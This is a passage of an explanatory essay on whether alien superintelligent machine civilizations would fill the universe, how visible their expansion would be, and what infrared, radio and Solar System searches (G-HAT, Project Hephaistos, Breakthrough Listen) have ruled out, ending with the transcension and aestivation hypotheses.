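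*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* cites simulations by the astronomer Duncan Forgan in which predatory machines that hunt probes generally don't reduce the number of probes by much. Evolution may be a better reason to doubt that probes would stay peaceful or hidden than to doubt that they would spread.

All of this assumes that someone can build a self-replicating machine. In 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas designed one with a 500-ton replicator that would take 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg use its mass as their upper limit. To justify a replicator of only 30 grams, they point to the acorn, which can weigh one gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. But nobody has an engineering plan for a machine that small, and an acorn grows in soil, with air and water around it, and doesn't carry instructions for building a rocket.

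Researchers have made some progress toward larger self-replicating machines. In the abstract of the 2022 paper *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, quoted by Centauri Dreams, the engineer Alex Ellery reports that his group has 3D-printed electric motors, potentially from materials that should be available in every star system. The group has also found a way to print circuits for neural networks from similar materials. Ellery concludes that self-replicating machines are feasible. Motors and circuits would provide movement and control, but a full replicator must also mine, refine and assemble every part it contains, including its own printer, and nobody has yet shown a machine that does this without outside supplies.

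A civilization that has been through an intelligence explosion would be better placed than Ellery's group to design a machine that can copy itself, since this is an intellectual task and a superintelligence should be good at it. The rocket equation and the dust would still limit it, so it would be more likely to develop small, reliable payloads than to escape those limits. Freitas's 500-ton replicator would already be enough for a slow spread through one galaxy.

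### What fraction of the universe would be full?

If probes can travel between galaxies, we can calculate how often civilizations would have to release them for most of the universe to be occupied by now. Each release is called a start here, and an intelligence explosion counts as one only if it produces self-spreading machines.

Take a universe that does not expand, in which starts occur at random with an average of *r* per unit of volume and time. From each start, machines spread in all directions at speed *u*. Now choose any point in space. A start that happened *s* years ago has reached that point if it lay within a distance *us*, in other words inside a sphere of volume (4π/3)*u*³*s*³. The expected number of starts that have reached the point is the sum over all possible ages, from zero up to the time *t* since starts became possible:

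∫₀ᵗ *r* · (4π/3)*u*³*s*³ *ds* = (π/3) *r* *u*³ *t*⁴

With an expected number *m*, the chance that no start has reached the point is *e*^(−*m*), so the filled fraction of the universe is

*f* = 1 − exp[−(π/3) *r* *u*³ *t*⁴]

Half of the universe is full when the expression (π/3) *r* *u*³ *t*⁴ equals ln 2, which gives

*r* = 3 ln 2 / (π *u*³ *t*⁴)

Suppose starts became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, so that *t* is 9.3 billion years, and machines spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Then *r* is about 0.09 starts per billion years in a cube a billion light years on each side. Over 9.3 billion years, that adds up to 0.8 starts per cube. Each cube contains roughly 290,000 galaxies, so one start per 350,000 galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe.

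*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, June 2026) does the calculation for an expanding universe and finds that even fewer starts are required.

| Speed of spread | Starts possible from | Galaxies per start, static universe | Galaxies per start, expanding universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| 0.1*c* | 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | 350,000 | 1 million |
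| Close to *c* | 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | 350 million | 1 billion |

The static calculation uses today's distances between galaxies, but galaxies were closer together when the early probes set out. Those probes could therefore pass more galaxies in every million years of flight than a probe launched now. This works against the other effect of expansion, which makes filling harder by carrying galaxies away from an approaching front.

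The later starting date is Kipping's most cautious choice. The oldest well-dated rocky planets formed 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and he adds the 4.5 billion years that the Earth needed to produce us. The earlier date allows for older planets and faster evolution. Switching between the two dates changes the result by a factor of about four, while raising the speed from 0.1*c* to nearly *c* increases it by a factor of a thousand, because the result is proportional to the cube of the speed.

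Kipping's model is deliberately simple. It assumes that every front travels at the same constant speed forever, that no galaxy reached by machines ever becomes empty again, and that the rate of starts is constant after the first date. Most changes that make the model more realistic would slow the filling, but only a large slowdown would matter. For example, if only one start in a thousand produced machines that kept going, one start per thousand galaxies would still fill half of the universe at a tenth of light speed.

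The universe goes from almost empty to almost full over a thousandfold increase in the rate of starts. If *r*½ is the rate that fills half of the universe, the formula becomes *f* = 1 − 2^(−*r*/*r*½). The universe is less than 1% full at a hundredth of that rate, 7% full at a tenth of it, and 99.9% full at ten times it. Since the odds that life begins on a planet are uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude, it would be a coincidence if the true rate fell in this narrow range.

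The universe would fill over billions of years, not almost at once, as Centauri Dreams suggests by comparing the half-full universe to water turning into steam. In the static formula, *t* is raised to the fourth power because each front grows in three dimensions and the number of fronts also increases with time. That makes growth steep, but if the universe were half full after 9.3 billion years, it would have been 10% full after 5.8 billion and would be 90% full after 12.6 billion. Cosmic expansion makes the change even more gradual. Any civilization that arose in between would have billions of years in a partly filled universe.

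Singularities could still have happened elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of bright galaxies in the observable universe at 170 billion, so one start per million galaxies would mean about 170,000 starts, and one per billion would mean 170. If there had been only one start in the observable universe, well under 1% of it would be full at either speed. That our own galaxy appears untouched is therefore weak evidence against rare starts. Observer selection also complicates any inference from it, because we could not have evolved in a galaxy that machines had already taken over.

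### How little warning a fast front gives

Light from a start at a distance *D* arrives after a time *D*/*c*, and machines that travel at speed *v* arrive after *D*/*v*. An observer can therefore see the front coming for a time of

*D* · (1/*v* − 1/*c*)

If a civilization began spreading a billion light years away, the delay between its first light reaching us and its front arriving would be a billion years at 0.5*c*, 111 million years at 0.9*c* and 10 million years at 0.99*c*, ignoring cosmic expansion. At 0.9*c*, the front has already covered nine tenths of the distance when the first light arrives.

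If a machine civilization began spreading at 0.99*c* from a billion light years away, we could see it today only if it started between 1,000 and 1,010 million years ago. If it started later, its light would not have reached us yet, and if it started earlier, its machines would already be here.

Consider all the machine civilizations that began spreading a given time ago. Those whose light has reached us started within a sphere around us. If their machines spread at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, those whose machines have reached us started within a smaller sphere, with *v*³ times the volume. A civilization could be visible without having reached us only if it started in the remaining 1 − *v*³ of the larger sphere. That share is 88% at half the speed of light but only 3% at 0.99*c*, so a singularity in our past light cone whose machines spread at 0.99*c* would very probably have reached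 us already.

Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, uses this geometry to estimate how many expanding civilizations we should see. He first limits how common they can be, because if they were too common, they would have taken nearly every galaxy before now, and a species like ours would be an implausibly late arrival. He sets the limit at the point where 63% of the universe is already occupied, which would put humanity among the last 7 to 10% of species to arise in an untouched galaxy. At that limit, the expected number of visible civilizations is 1/*v*³ − 1, where *v* is their expansion speed as a fraction of light speed.

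| Speed of spread | Warning from a billion light years | Expected number visible | Chance of at least one | Share of the sky they cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 1 billion years | 7 | 99.9% | 12% |
| 0.8*c* | 250 million years | 0.95 | 61% | 1.2% |
| 0.9*c* | 111 million years | 0.37 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 0.99*c* | 10 million years | 0.03 | 3% | 0.003% |

These values are close to the best case for a search, because the expected number falls in proportion to the rate at which civilizations start. At a tenth of Olson's limit, we should expect to see 0.7 civilizations if they spread at half the speed of light and 0.04 if they spread at 0.9*c*. We have a good chance of seeing one that spreads faster than half the speed of light only if the rate is within about a factor of ten of the limit. Olson models our ignorance of the rate in several ways, and the chance that it is so close to the limit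 ranges from about 0.1% to 10%. He concludes that we should normally expect to see no expanding civilizations, however carefully we look.

Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that the empty sky is more puzzling because millions of galaxies are within reach. Olson accepts that probes can cross between galaxies, but points out that fast ones would be nearly impossible to see before they arrived. Both can be right. If such expansions start often, the absence of machines here needs an explanation, but if they start rarely or the probes are fast, we should expect to see no expansion elsewhere.

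Olson's conclusion depends on the speed of expansion, and he gives two reasons to expect a high one. Humans already have plans for small probes that would travel at a fifth of the speed of light, and every mature civilization that wants to expand should push its speed close to the practical limit. The difficulty of braking is a reason to doubt that the speed would be so high. Unless a civilization has antimatter rockets, magnetic sails or something better, a speed near 0.5*c* is more plausible than 0.99*c*, and the expansion fronts would then be much easier to see.

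Civilizations that spread more slowly would be even easier to see. If one began spreading at a tenth of the speed of light from a billion light years away, it would be visible for nine billion years before its machines arrived. If such civilizations had filled half of the universe, about 700 of them should be visible from here. We should expect to see one even if only one had begun per 700 million galaxies and they had filled only about 0.1% of the universe. Seeing none would be far stronger evidence against civilizations this slow than an untouched Milky Way, provided astronomers could recognize a galaxy that machines had altered.

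## What have searches for alien technology ruled out?

Astronomers would recognize a galaxy full of machines mainly by its heat. Machines that run on starlight turn its energy into heat, and in empty space the only steady way to lose heat is to radiate it. A machine that absorbed more energy than it radiated would get hotter and radiate more until the two were equal. The machines would therefore take in mostly visible light and give off infrared, whatever they used the energy for.

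### The temperature of a Dyson sphere

A closed Dyson sphere absorbs its star's whole luminosity *L*. The inner surface radiates too, but that radiation only hits another part of the inside, so energy can escape only through the outer surface, which has an area of 4π*R*². Each square metre of a perfectly black surface at temperature *T* radiates *σT*⁴ watts, where *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^−8. If the sphere radiates as much as it absorbs, then

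*T* = [*L* / (4π*R*²*σ*)]^(1/4)

The Sun emits 3.83 × 10^26 watts. A sphere around it with the radius of the Earth's orbit would have to radiate 1,361 watts from each square metre, which requires a temperature of 394 K, or about 121 °C. A sparse swarm at the same distance would be cooler, about 331 K, because its collectors could radiate from both sides.

A larger sphere spreads the same heat over more area, so it is cooler and shines at longer wavelengths. The wavelength at which it shines brightest, in micrometres, is 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvins.

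| Temperature of a closed sphere around the Sun | Radius, in Earth orbits | Brightest wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| 700 K | 0.32 | 4.1 micrometres |
| 394 K | 1 | 7.4 micrometres |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 9.7 micrometres |
| 100 K | 15.5 | 29 micrometres |
| 30 K | 172 | 97 micrometres |

The Earth's atmosphere absorbs much of this light and glows at the same wavelengths, so astronomers look for it from space. Most searches rely on WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in 2010 at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometres. The James Webb Space Telescope sees far more detail at similar wavelengths, but only in a tiny patch of sky at a time. A civilization could evade WISE with a very cold sphere, but a sphere at 30 K would need 30,000 times the surface area of one at 394 K to radiate the same power.

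Energy can also leave in forms other than heat. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, keep track of it with four quantities, each a fraction of the starlight available: the starlight that a civilization absorbs (*α*), the energy it generates by other means (*ε*), its waste heat (*γ*) and the energy it disposes of in any other way (*ν*). Because energy is conserved, a civilization in a steady state has

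*α* + *ε* = *γ* + *ν*

It could keep *γ* small by beaming energy away or storing it, both of which count towards *ν*. But energy beamed away can't power local computation, and stores fill up. Even in the most compact form physics allows, a million years of the Sun's output would have the mass of almost two Moons.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

Griffith and colleagues searched the WISE catalogue for Type III civilizations as part of the G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies). They started with 202,851 sources that looked larger than a point at 12 micrometres and lay well away from the plane of the Milky Way. They removed image faults, stars and nebulae by computer and by eye, and kept the 563 reddest objects. They estimate that the search covered about 100,000 galaxies that would have looked larger than a point to WISE if they had glowed strongly in the infrared. The only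 earlier search of this kind in a refereed journal had covered 163 galaxies.

Griffith and colleagues modelled each galaxy as a population of old stars plus waste heat at 100 to 600 K. Real galaxies also contain dust, which absorbs starlight and gives off infrared much as a swarm of collectors would. They counted the dust's infrared as waste heat too, so the model gives an upper limit on the waste heat from aliens in each galaxy. No galaxy's limit was above 85% of its starlight. Fifty had limits above 50%, including Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies that is forming stars rapidly. The researchers thought that all fifty were natural but had not verified this rigorously. For a civilization that gets its energy from something other than starlight, they could rule out only a supply of more than 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight.

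In 2015, Michael Garrett compared the infrared and radio brightness of 93 of the G-HAT galaxies. In ordinary galaxies the two rise together, because young stars heat dust and produce radio waves when they explode. Waste heat from alien technology would add infrared but not radio. Most of the 93 galaxies followed the usual relation, although nine stood out. Garrett concluded that Type III civilizations are very rare or absent in the nearby universe.

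If the 100,000 galaxies were independent of one another, finding none above the threshold would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than three in 100,000 have such a civilization. But if machines spread from galaxy to galaxy, those that had travelled a few hundred million light years would have taken over thousands of neighbouring galaxies, and the sample would contain far fewer than 100,000 separate chances. G-HAT is therefore good evidence that no expansion using that much energy has spread through our part of the universe, but weaker evidence about how often one starts. WISE would also have missed any takeover too recent for its light to have reached us. For a galaxy 300 million light years away, that means any takeover in the last 300 million years.

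The detection threshold is also high. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, a civilization that enclosed a billion average stars would turn only 1% of the starlight into waste heat. That would go unnoticed in a dusty spiral galaxy like ours. Elliptical galaxies with little dust are better places to look, because even a few percent of the starlight turned into waste heat would stand out there.

### Dyson spheres that turned out to be galaxies

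Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars in the Milky Way. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, began with about five million stars within 1,000 light years whose distances the Gaia satellite had measured. They kept the roughly 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres and compared them with 220,745 models of partial Dyson spheres, made by altering the measured light of 265 ordinary stars. Each modelled sphere absorbs at least a tenth of its star's light, re-emits that energy as infrared, and has a temperature between 100 and 700 K.

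About 11,000 stars fitted one of the models. A neural network excluded those in dusty nebulae, and further checks removed young stars, weak detections and images in which two objects overlapped. Seven candidates remained, all M dwarfs.

Dust, the obvious natural explanation, fitted these stars badly. Discs of dust that turn this much starlight into infrared usually surround young stars or stars whose planets have recently collided, and astronomers have rarely seen them around M dwarfs. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, calculated the masses, sizes and surface gravities of the seven stars and found that they were ordinary middle-aged M dwarfs. Their spectra of two of these stars, and of three similar ones whose infrared signal had been too weak for the original list, showed no clear signs of youth.

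The other possible source of the heat was a distant galaxy behind the star. WISE's resolution is coarse by modern standards, and it blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22. Some galaxies are almost invisible in ordinary light but very bright in the infrared because hot dust hides their central black hole. If one lay behind an M dwarf, WISE would record a normal star with unexplained heat. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven stars, candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs seldom emit steady radio waves that strong, but galaxies with active black holes often do. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) showed that the source near G is such a galaxy and that the star itself emits no detectable radio waves.

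In July 2026, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues published Webb telescope observations of candidates D and E in *Project Hephaistos*. A Dyson sphere of the inferred temperature around such dim stars would be no wider than about 0.01 arcseconds, more than ten times too small for Webb to separate from the star, so the two would look like a single point. Instead, the images show a second object about one arcsecond from each star, and the spectra place both objects in the distant universe. At 15 micrometres, the star supplies only about 2% of the light of candidate D and 10% of candidate E. The stars' own light matches that of ordinary M dwarfs.

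Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, examined the others by measuring whether the infrared comes from exactly where the star is. With their results, the list of ten stars looks like this:

| Candidate | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | Webb shows a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star | Explained |
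| G | The excess infrared is centred on an active galaxy five arcseconds away | Explained |
| B, C | The infrared is centred on a radio source (B) or a faint galaxy (C), not on the star | Almost certainly background galaxies |
| A | A radio source overlaps the star | Probably a background galaxy |
| F, H, J | Small shifts in position, or faint neighbours | Uncertain |
| I | No neighbour found, but the infrared signal is weak | Uncertain |

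Ren and colleagues found no obvious sign of contamination at candidate D, but Webb found a galaxy there. The galaxy is so closely aligned with the star that it leaves almost no shift in position for WISE to measure. Without sharper images, finding no sign of contamination at an uncertain case such as candidate I would therefore be only weak evidence that there is none.

Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies but expected them to explain only a few of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues attribute the mistake to a selection effect. The original estimate put the chance of a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at about 1.2 in 100,000, which gives two or three cases among the roughly 200,000 stars that, by their count, had long-wavelength detections. But many stars are too faint for WISE to detect at those wavelengths on their own, and a bright galaxy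 behind one of them can add enough light for the star to be included in the sample. The same chance applied to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. That number is too high because the later checks would catch many of the overlaps. Nobody has yet counted the faint, very red galaxies that would pass those checks, but chance alignments could plausibly account for every candidate.

Other searches may face the same problem. Corbet mentions a 2024 search by Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg that produced 54 candidates with excess infrared. He also mentions KIC 8462852, a star whose deep, irregular dips in brightness prompted talk of a partial Dyson sphere. Radio and optical searches of the star found no signal, and several natural causes could explain the dips.

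Even if every candidate were explained, the Milky Way could still contain many Dyson spheres. The project's first paper, in 2022, used more than 100 million stars and set an upper limit, in the best case, of one Dyson sphere per 100,000 stars. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that still allows a million of them. The later search is more sensitive nearby, but its filters could have discarded a real Dyson sphere, for example one in front of a nebula. If 10,000 intelligence explosions in the Milky Way had each left exactly one Dyson sphere, the five million stars in the later search would contain 0.5 of them on average, so finding none would not be surprising.

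### Listening to a thousand stars

A civilization needs much less technology to be detectable by radio than to build a Dyson sphere. Price and colleagues (2020), in *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life*, observed 1,327 stars within about 160 light years with the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia and the Parkes telescope in Australia, at frequencies between 1.10 and 3.45 gigahertz. They looked for signals in a very narrow band of frequencies, which nature doesn't seem to produce. The telescopes switched back and forth between each star and a nearby patch of sky. A signal counted only if it vanished whenever the telescope pointed away from the star, and no signal met this test.

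The Green Bank search could detect a transmitter that appeared as bright as one radiating 2.1 × 10^12 watts equally in all directions. The planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico used only about a million watts, but it focused them so tightly that, within its beam, it appeared as bright as a transmitter radiating about 2 × 10^13 watts in all directions. The search could therefore have found a copy of Arecibo's radar around any of the stars observed at Green Bank, provided that the radar was pointing at us during the observation. To be detected from 10,000 light years away, an equally focused transmitter would need nearly 4,000 times the power of the faintest one that Green Bank could detect at 160 light years.

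The sample is tiny compared with the Galaxy. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) gives a deliberately optimistic example in which one new technological species appears in the Galaxy every year and lasts for 1,000 years. About 1,000 such species would exist today, or one for every 100 million stars. A survey of 1,327 stars would have about a one in 75,000 chance of including even one.

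To detect a radio transmitter, a telescope has to point at the right star and also match the transmitter's frequency, bandwidth, power and schedule. In 2018, Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar multiplied such factors together and compared the fraction of possibilities that radio astronomers had searched to a hot tub's worth of water from the Earth's oceans. That fraction depends on which possibilities one counts, and most of them may contain no transmitters, but it shows why finding no signal at one frequency on one day proves little.

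A few signals have looked promising. The best known is the "Wow" signal, which a radio telescope in Ohio picked up in 1977. Nobody has detected it again, and one recent proposal is that it came from a cloud of hydrogen that brightened suddenly. A signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, turned out to come from human technology. As of December 2025, Corbet knew of no confirmed candidate.

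### Small machines near home

The asteroid belt still exists, so if self-replicating probes have reached the Solar System, they can't have gone on copying themselves without limit. At one copy every 500 years, Freitas's 500-ton replicator would consume the belt's mass in 52 doublings, or about 26,000 years, if nothing stopped it and it could use all the material.

Ruling out a few quiet machines is much harder. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2012) concluded that probes about as large as our own would probably remain unnoticed, because space is vast and searches have been limited. Even at its brightest, a ten-metre object in the asteroid belt that was as reflective as a typical asteroid would be about 400 times too faint to appear in a single image from the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which was built to find faint moving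 objects.

Their paper treats the question as one of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a probe is somewhere in the Solar System, and that it is equally likely to be in any of the possible places. If a perfect search of 1% of those places finds nothing, the probability falls only to 49.7%. It would fall to 9% if the search covered 90% of them and found nothing.

The Moon is a good place to start looking for alien artefacts, since it has no weather and little geological activity to destroy them. Davies and Wagner (2013), in *Searching for alien artifacts on the moon*, proposed using images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which show details down to about half a metre. A person who inspected one square kilometre every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 36 years to cover the Moon's 38 million square kilometres, so Davies and Wagner suggested using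 software and volunteers. Corbet notes that people have made few direct searches for artefacts on the surface of the Moon or Mars. Even a complete search of the images would miss anything that was buried or looked like a boulder.

Machines that mined and built things might leave lasting chemical traces. In his 2022 paper on self-replicating probes, Alex Ellery suggests looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which nuclear reactors could have left. He thinks mining on asteroids would be harder to distinguish from natural processes.

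People have also claimed to see alien machines directly. The astronomer Avi Loeb has suggested that 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that crossed the Solar System in 2017, was artificial, but other astronomers dispute this. Crawford sees no persuasive evidence that unidentified objects in Earth's skies are extraterrestrial, and government studies, including one by NASA, have found no definitive evidence that they are.

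### What an active planet keeps

The Earth is the one place scientists have examined closely, but geological processes destroy most traces of its past. Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked in *The Silurian hypothesis* whether geologists could tell if an industrial civilization had existed here millions of years before humans. They don't believe one did, but they used the question to work out what traces such a civilization would leave.

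Buildings and machines would disappear first. The oldest large piece of exposed land surface, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. The sea floor lasts longer, but hardly any of it is older than 170 million years, because old ocean crust sinks into the Earth's interior. Fossils would be a poor guide, since few animals leave any, and a species that existed for only 100,000 years might leave none that anyone found. Cities cover less than 1% of the planet, so a geologist would also have to dig in the right place.

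After a few million years, the evidence would be mostly chemical. Burning coal and oil changes the proportions of carbon isotopes in sediment worldwide, and industry spreads metals, fertilizer and plastic. These changes would leave a thin layer that resembled one left by a natural upheaval. About 56 million years ago, for example, a large release of carbon warmed the Earth by 5 to 7 °C, and the carbon isotopes in rocks from that time shifted in the same direction as they are shifting now. The best clues would be substances that nature hardly ever makes, such as certain synthetic chemicals or plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 80 million years.

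Schmidt and Frank also point out that a civilization has to become more sustainable to last longer, and that a more sustainable civilization leaves less evidence in the rock. A small robotic outpost would leave even less than an industrial society. The geological record therefore can't rule out visits to Earth in the distant past, although, as Crawford argues, the unbroken history of life here rules out a permanent takeover.

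### Which singularities the searches exclude

| Search | Region | What it would have detected | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-HAT, by Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 nearby galaxies | Waste heat at 100 to 600 K from more than 85% of a galaxy's starlight | Smaller or colder energy use; changes too recent for their light to have arrived |
| Project Hephaistos, by Suazo and colleagues | Five million stars within 1,000 light years | Many spheres that cover at least 10% of a star, at 100 to 700 K | Thinner or colder swarms; stars too faint for WISE; spheres that looked like nebulae or blends |
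| Breakthrough Listen, by Price and colleagues | 1,327 stars within 160 light years | Narrowband beams about as bright as Arecibo's, aimed at us during the observation | Other frequencies; broadband signals; silent machines |
| Asteroid surveys and spacecraft images | The Solar System | Dismantled moons or an asteroid belt turned into machines | Objects a few metres across; anything buried |
| Geology | The Earth | A lasting takeover of the planet | Brief visits; small outposts |

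The searches are best at ruling out a singularity whose machines fill a galaxy and capture most of its starlight. That has not happened in the Milky Way, where we can see the stars shining. It also had not happened in any of the G-HAT galaxies when the light we observe left them, unless the machines gave off heat outside the range that WISE could detect. The searches also make it very unlikely that a civilization has put Dyson spheres around many of the stars near us. If one star in a thousand had a Dyson sphere, the Hephaistos sample would include about 5,000 of them.

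Neither survey excludes a singularity that stayed in one planetary system and used less than a tenth of its star's light. This is a weak restriction on a superintelligence, because a tenth of the Sun's output is about two trillion times the power that humanity uses. A civilization within 1,000 light years of Earth could use about that much power without making the list of candidates. A complete Dyson sphere on the far side of the Galaxy would be outside the Hephaistos sample. The searches constrain what a superintelligence did with matter and energy, but they don't measure intelligence itself.

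### Crawford's programme

The planetary scientist Ian Crawford thinks several kinds of search together could narrow the possibilities. He wants astronomers to extend radio and optical searches, look for waste heat with better instruments, and study the atmospheres of planets around other stars for signs of life and industry. He also wants a systematic search for artefacts in the Solar System. Such a search could find an object that reached the Moon at any time in the last 4.5 billion years, whereas a radio search succeeds only if the signal arrives while someone is listening.

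His optimistic example shows how large this advantage could be. If a new technological species appeared every year, only 1,000 would exist now, but about ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, roughly one for every ten stars. Even if very few of them sent anything here, there could have been many visits. The example is a limiting case because it assumes that life, intelligence and technology appear wherever they can. Failure to find artefacts would therefore be evidence mainly against histories with so many technological species.

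Crawford's most unusual proposal is to search lunar soil for grains of alloys that nature doesn't make, which could have arrived without anyone visiting. In the 1990s, Alexey Arkhipov pointed out that a civilization that works in space will produce debris, as humanity already has. Light from the star pushes the smallest specks, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, out of the system, and they drift through the Galaxy. Abandoned structures that collide and grind themselves down would add more. Some of these specks should have fallen on the Moon. Even a civilization that hid its signals and sent no probes might have been unable to stop its dust from escaping.

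Crawford cites work by Lewis Pinault and others on what a cubic metre of lunar soil might reveal. That volume could hold up to a billion billion grains of this size, and searchers would have to recognize an artificial one among them and rule out contamination from human spacecraft. To draw conclusions from finding none, they would also need to know how much debris a typical civilization releases and how much survives the journey. A single confirmed grain would prove that another technological species had existed, but not that its machines had become superintelligent.

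Crawford also suggests comparing the number of planets with rich biospheres to the number with signs of technology, since a whole biosphere would be difficult to hide. If life were common but technology absent, civilizations might be hiding, or some step between complex life and technology might almost never happen. We might not be able to tell which with telescopes, and Crawford thinks we may eventually need to send interstellar probes to find out.

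## Could a superintelligence survive for billions of years and stay unseen?

If other civilizations are hiding, the oldest have probably been hiding for hundreds of millions of years or more. Their machines must have lasted that long without ever using enough matter or energy for us to notice.

Surviving for billions of years seems easier than staying unseen. Suppose a machine mind keeps several complete copies of itself far apart. Each copy has a 10% chance of failing in any given million years, and at the end of each such period the surviving copies replace the lost ones. With three copies, the chance that all fail in the same period is one in 1,000, which gives the mind about a 37% chance of surviving for a billion years. With six copies, the chance of surviving that long is 99.9%. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) cites a proof that a system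 can have some chance of lasting forever if it adds copies at a slow, logarithmic rate, but notes that physical limits such as proton decay would eventually interfere. These results assume that the copies fail independently, but a shared design flaw or a war between the copies could destroy them all together.

Staying unseen for that long is harder to explain, because a superintelligence could do a great deal with a star's energy and would need a reason not to use it.

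### Turning inward

In 2012 the futurist John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilizations put their effort into ever denser and more efficient computing instead of spreading outward. He thought that such civilizations would invariably end up leaving our universe. Denser computers can be faster because signals have less distance to travel. A signal moving at the speed of light crosses a computer one centimetre wide in about 0.03 billionths of a second, but takes over a billion times longer to cross one as wide as the Earth. A mind whose parts must constantly exchange signals therefore has a reason to stay small.

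A small machine also has little surface area to radiate heat from. By the formula for the temperature of a Dyson sphere, a ball with a radius of 10 kilometres at 300 K can radiate about 0.6 trillion watts, some 3% of the power that humanity uses. Present telescopes could not detect that heat at the distance of another star. If the same ball used the Sun's whole output, it would reach 1.5 million degrees and shine in X-rays. A dense computer is therefore hard to detect only if it needs little power, and a civilization that wanted to use more power would have to spread its machines out or build more of them.

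*The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also attributes our failure to detect advanced civilizations to a kind of transcension. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) argues that a civilization could devote nearly all its resources to concentrated computing and still send a tiny fraction to other stars as insurance, because concentrated computing is vulnerable to a local catastrophe. Transcension would rule this out only if the last joule spent on computing at home were always worth more than the first joule spent on a backup. Smart's hypothesis may well describe where most of a civilization's effort goes, but it doesn't fully explain why the civilization would send nothing out at all.

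### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the older civilizations are asleep. Their aestivation hypothesis takes its name from the sleep in which some animals pass a hot summer, and it relies on a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least this much energy as heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. A computer can avoid the energy loss from erasing bits in most of its steps by making them reversible, which means keeping enough information to run each step backward. It can't avoid the loss entirely, because it must erase some bits to correct errors and free memory.

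A computer has to release its heat into its surroundings, and the coldest surroundings available everywhere are the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 K. This radiation cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of 2.7 × 10^−30 K, set by the accelerating expansion. A joule would then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Converting the Earth's mass entirely into energy then would power about a hundred times as much computing as converting the whole observable universe now. A civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore collect material early, use very little of it, and wait. The wait need not feel long, because a mind that runs on a computer can switch itself off.

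The factor of 10^30 is an upper limit. A real civilization would be warmer than the floor, partly because of its own waste heat.

| Temperature of the computer | Situation | Erasures per joule, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | Background radiation now | 1 |
| 7.6 × 10^−6 K | A civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies uses up its fuel in 10^33 years | About 360,000 |
| 10^−8 K | Further cooling no longer helps to prevent errors | About 270 million |
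| 2.7 × 10^−30 K | The floor | About 10^30 |

Sandberg and colleagues call the version in which computing takes place at 10^−8 K more realistic. The cosmic background radiation will be that cold in about 270 billion years. The same energy would then allow 270 million times as much computation, which would still be worth waiting for. But their example runs for more than 10^44 years, which is possible only if protons last that long.

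Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, deny that a civilization gains anything by waiting now. They point out that computers use up negentropy rather than energy as such. Negentropy is the difference between a system's disorder and the most disorder it could hold with the same energy. Erasing a random bit moves its disorder elsewhere, and any system below its maximum disorder can absorb it.

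Imagine a hot tank of water and a cold one. A heat engine between them produces work, and the work drives a machine that wipes a memory and passes the disorder to the cold tank. This can continue until the tanks are equally warm. The number of bits that the machine can erase is

*N* = (*S*max − *S*) / (*k* ln 2)

where *S* is the entropy, or disorder, of the two tanks at the start and *S*max is their entropy at the end. Two tanks with a tonne of water each, one at 280 K and the other at 360 K, could pay for about 7 × 10^27 erasures. The temperature of outer space doesn't appear in the formula, so the number is the same today as in a trillion years. Landauer's formula still holds inside the machine, but the heat goes into the cold tank, from which the civilization can recover what it put there.

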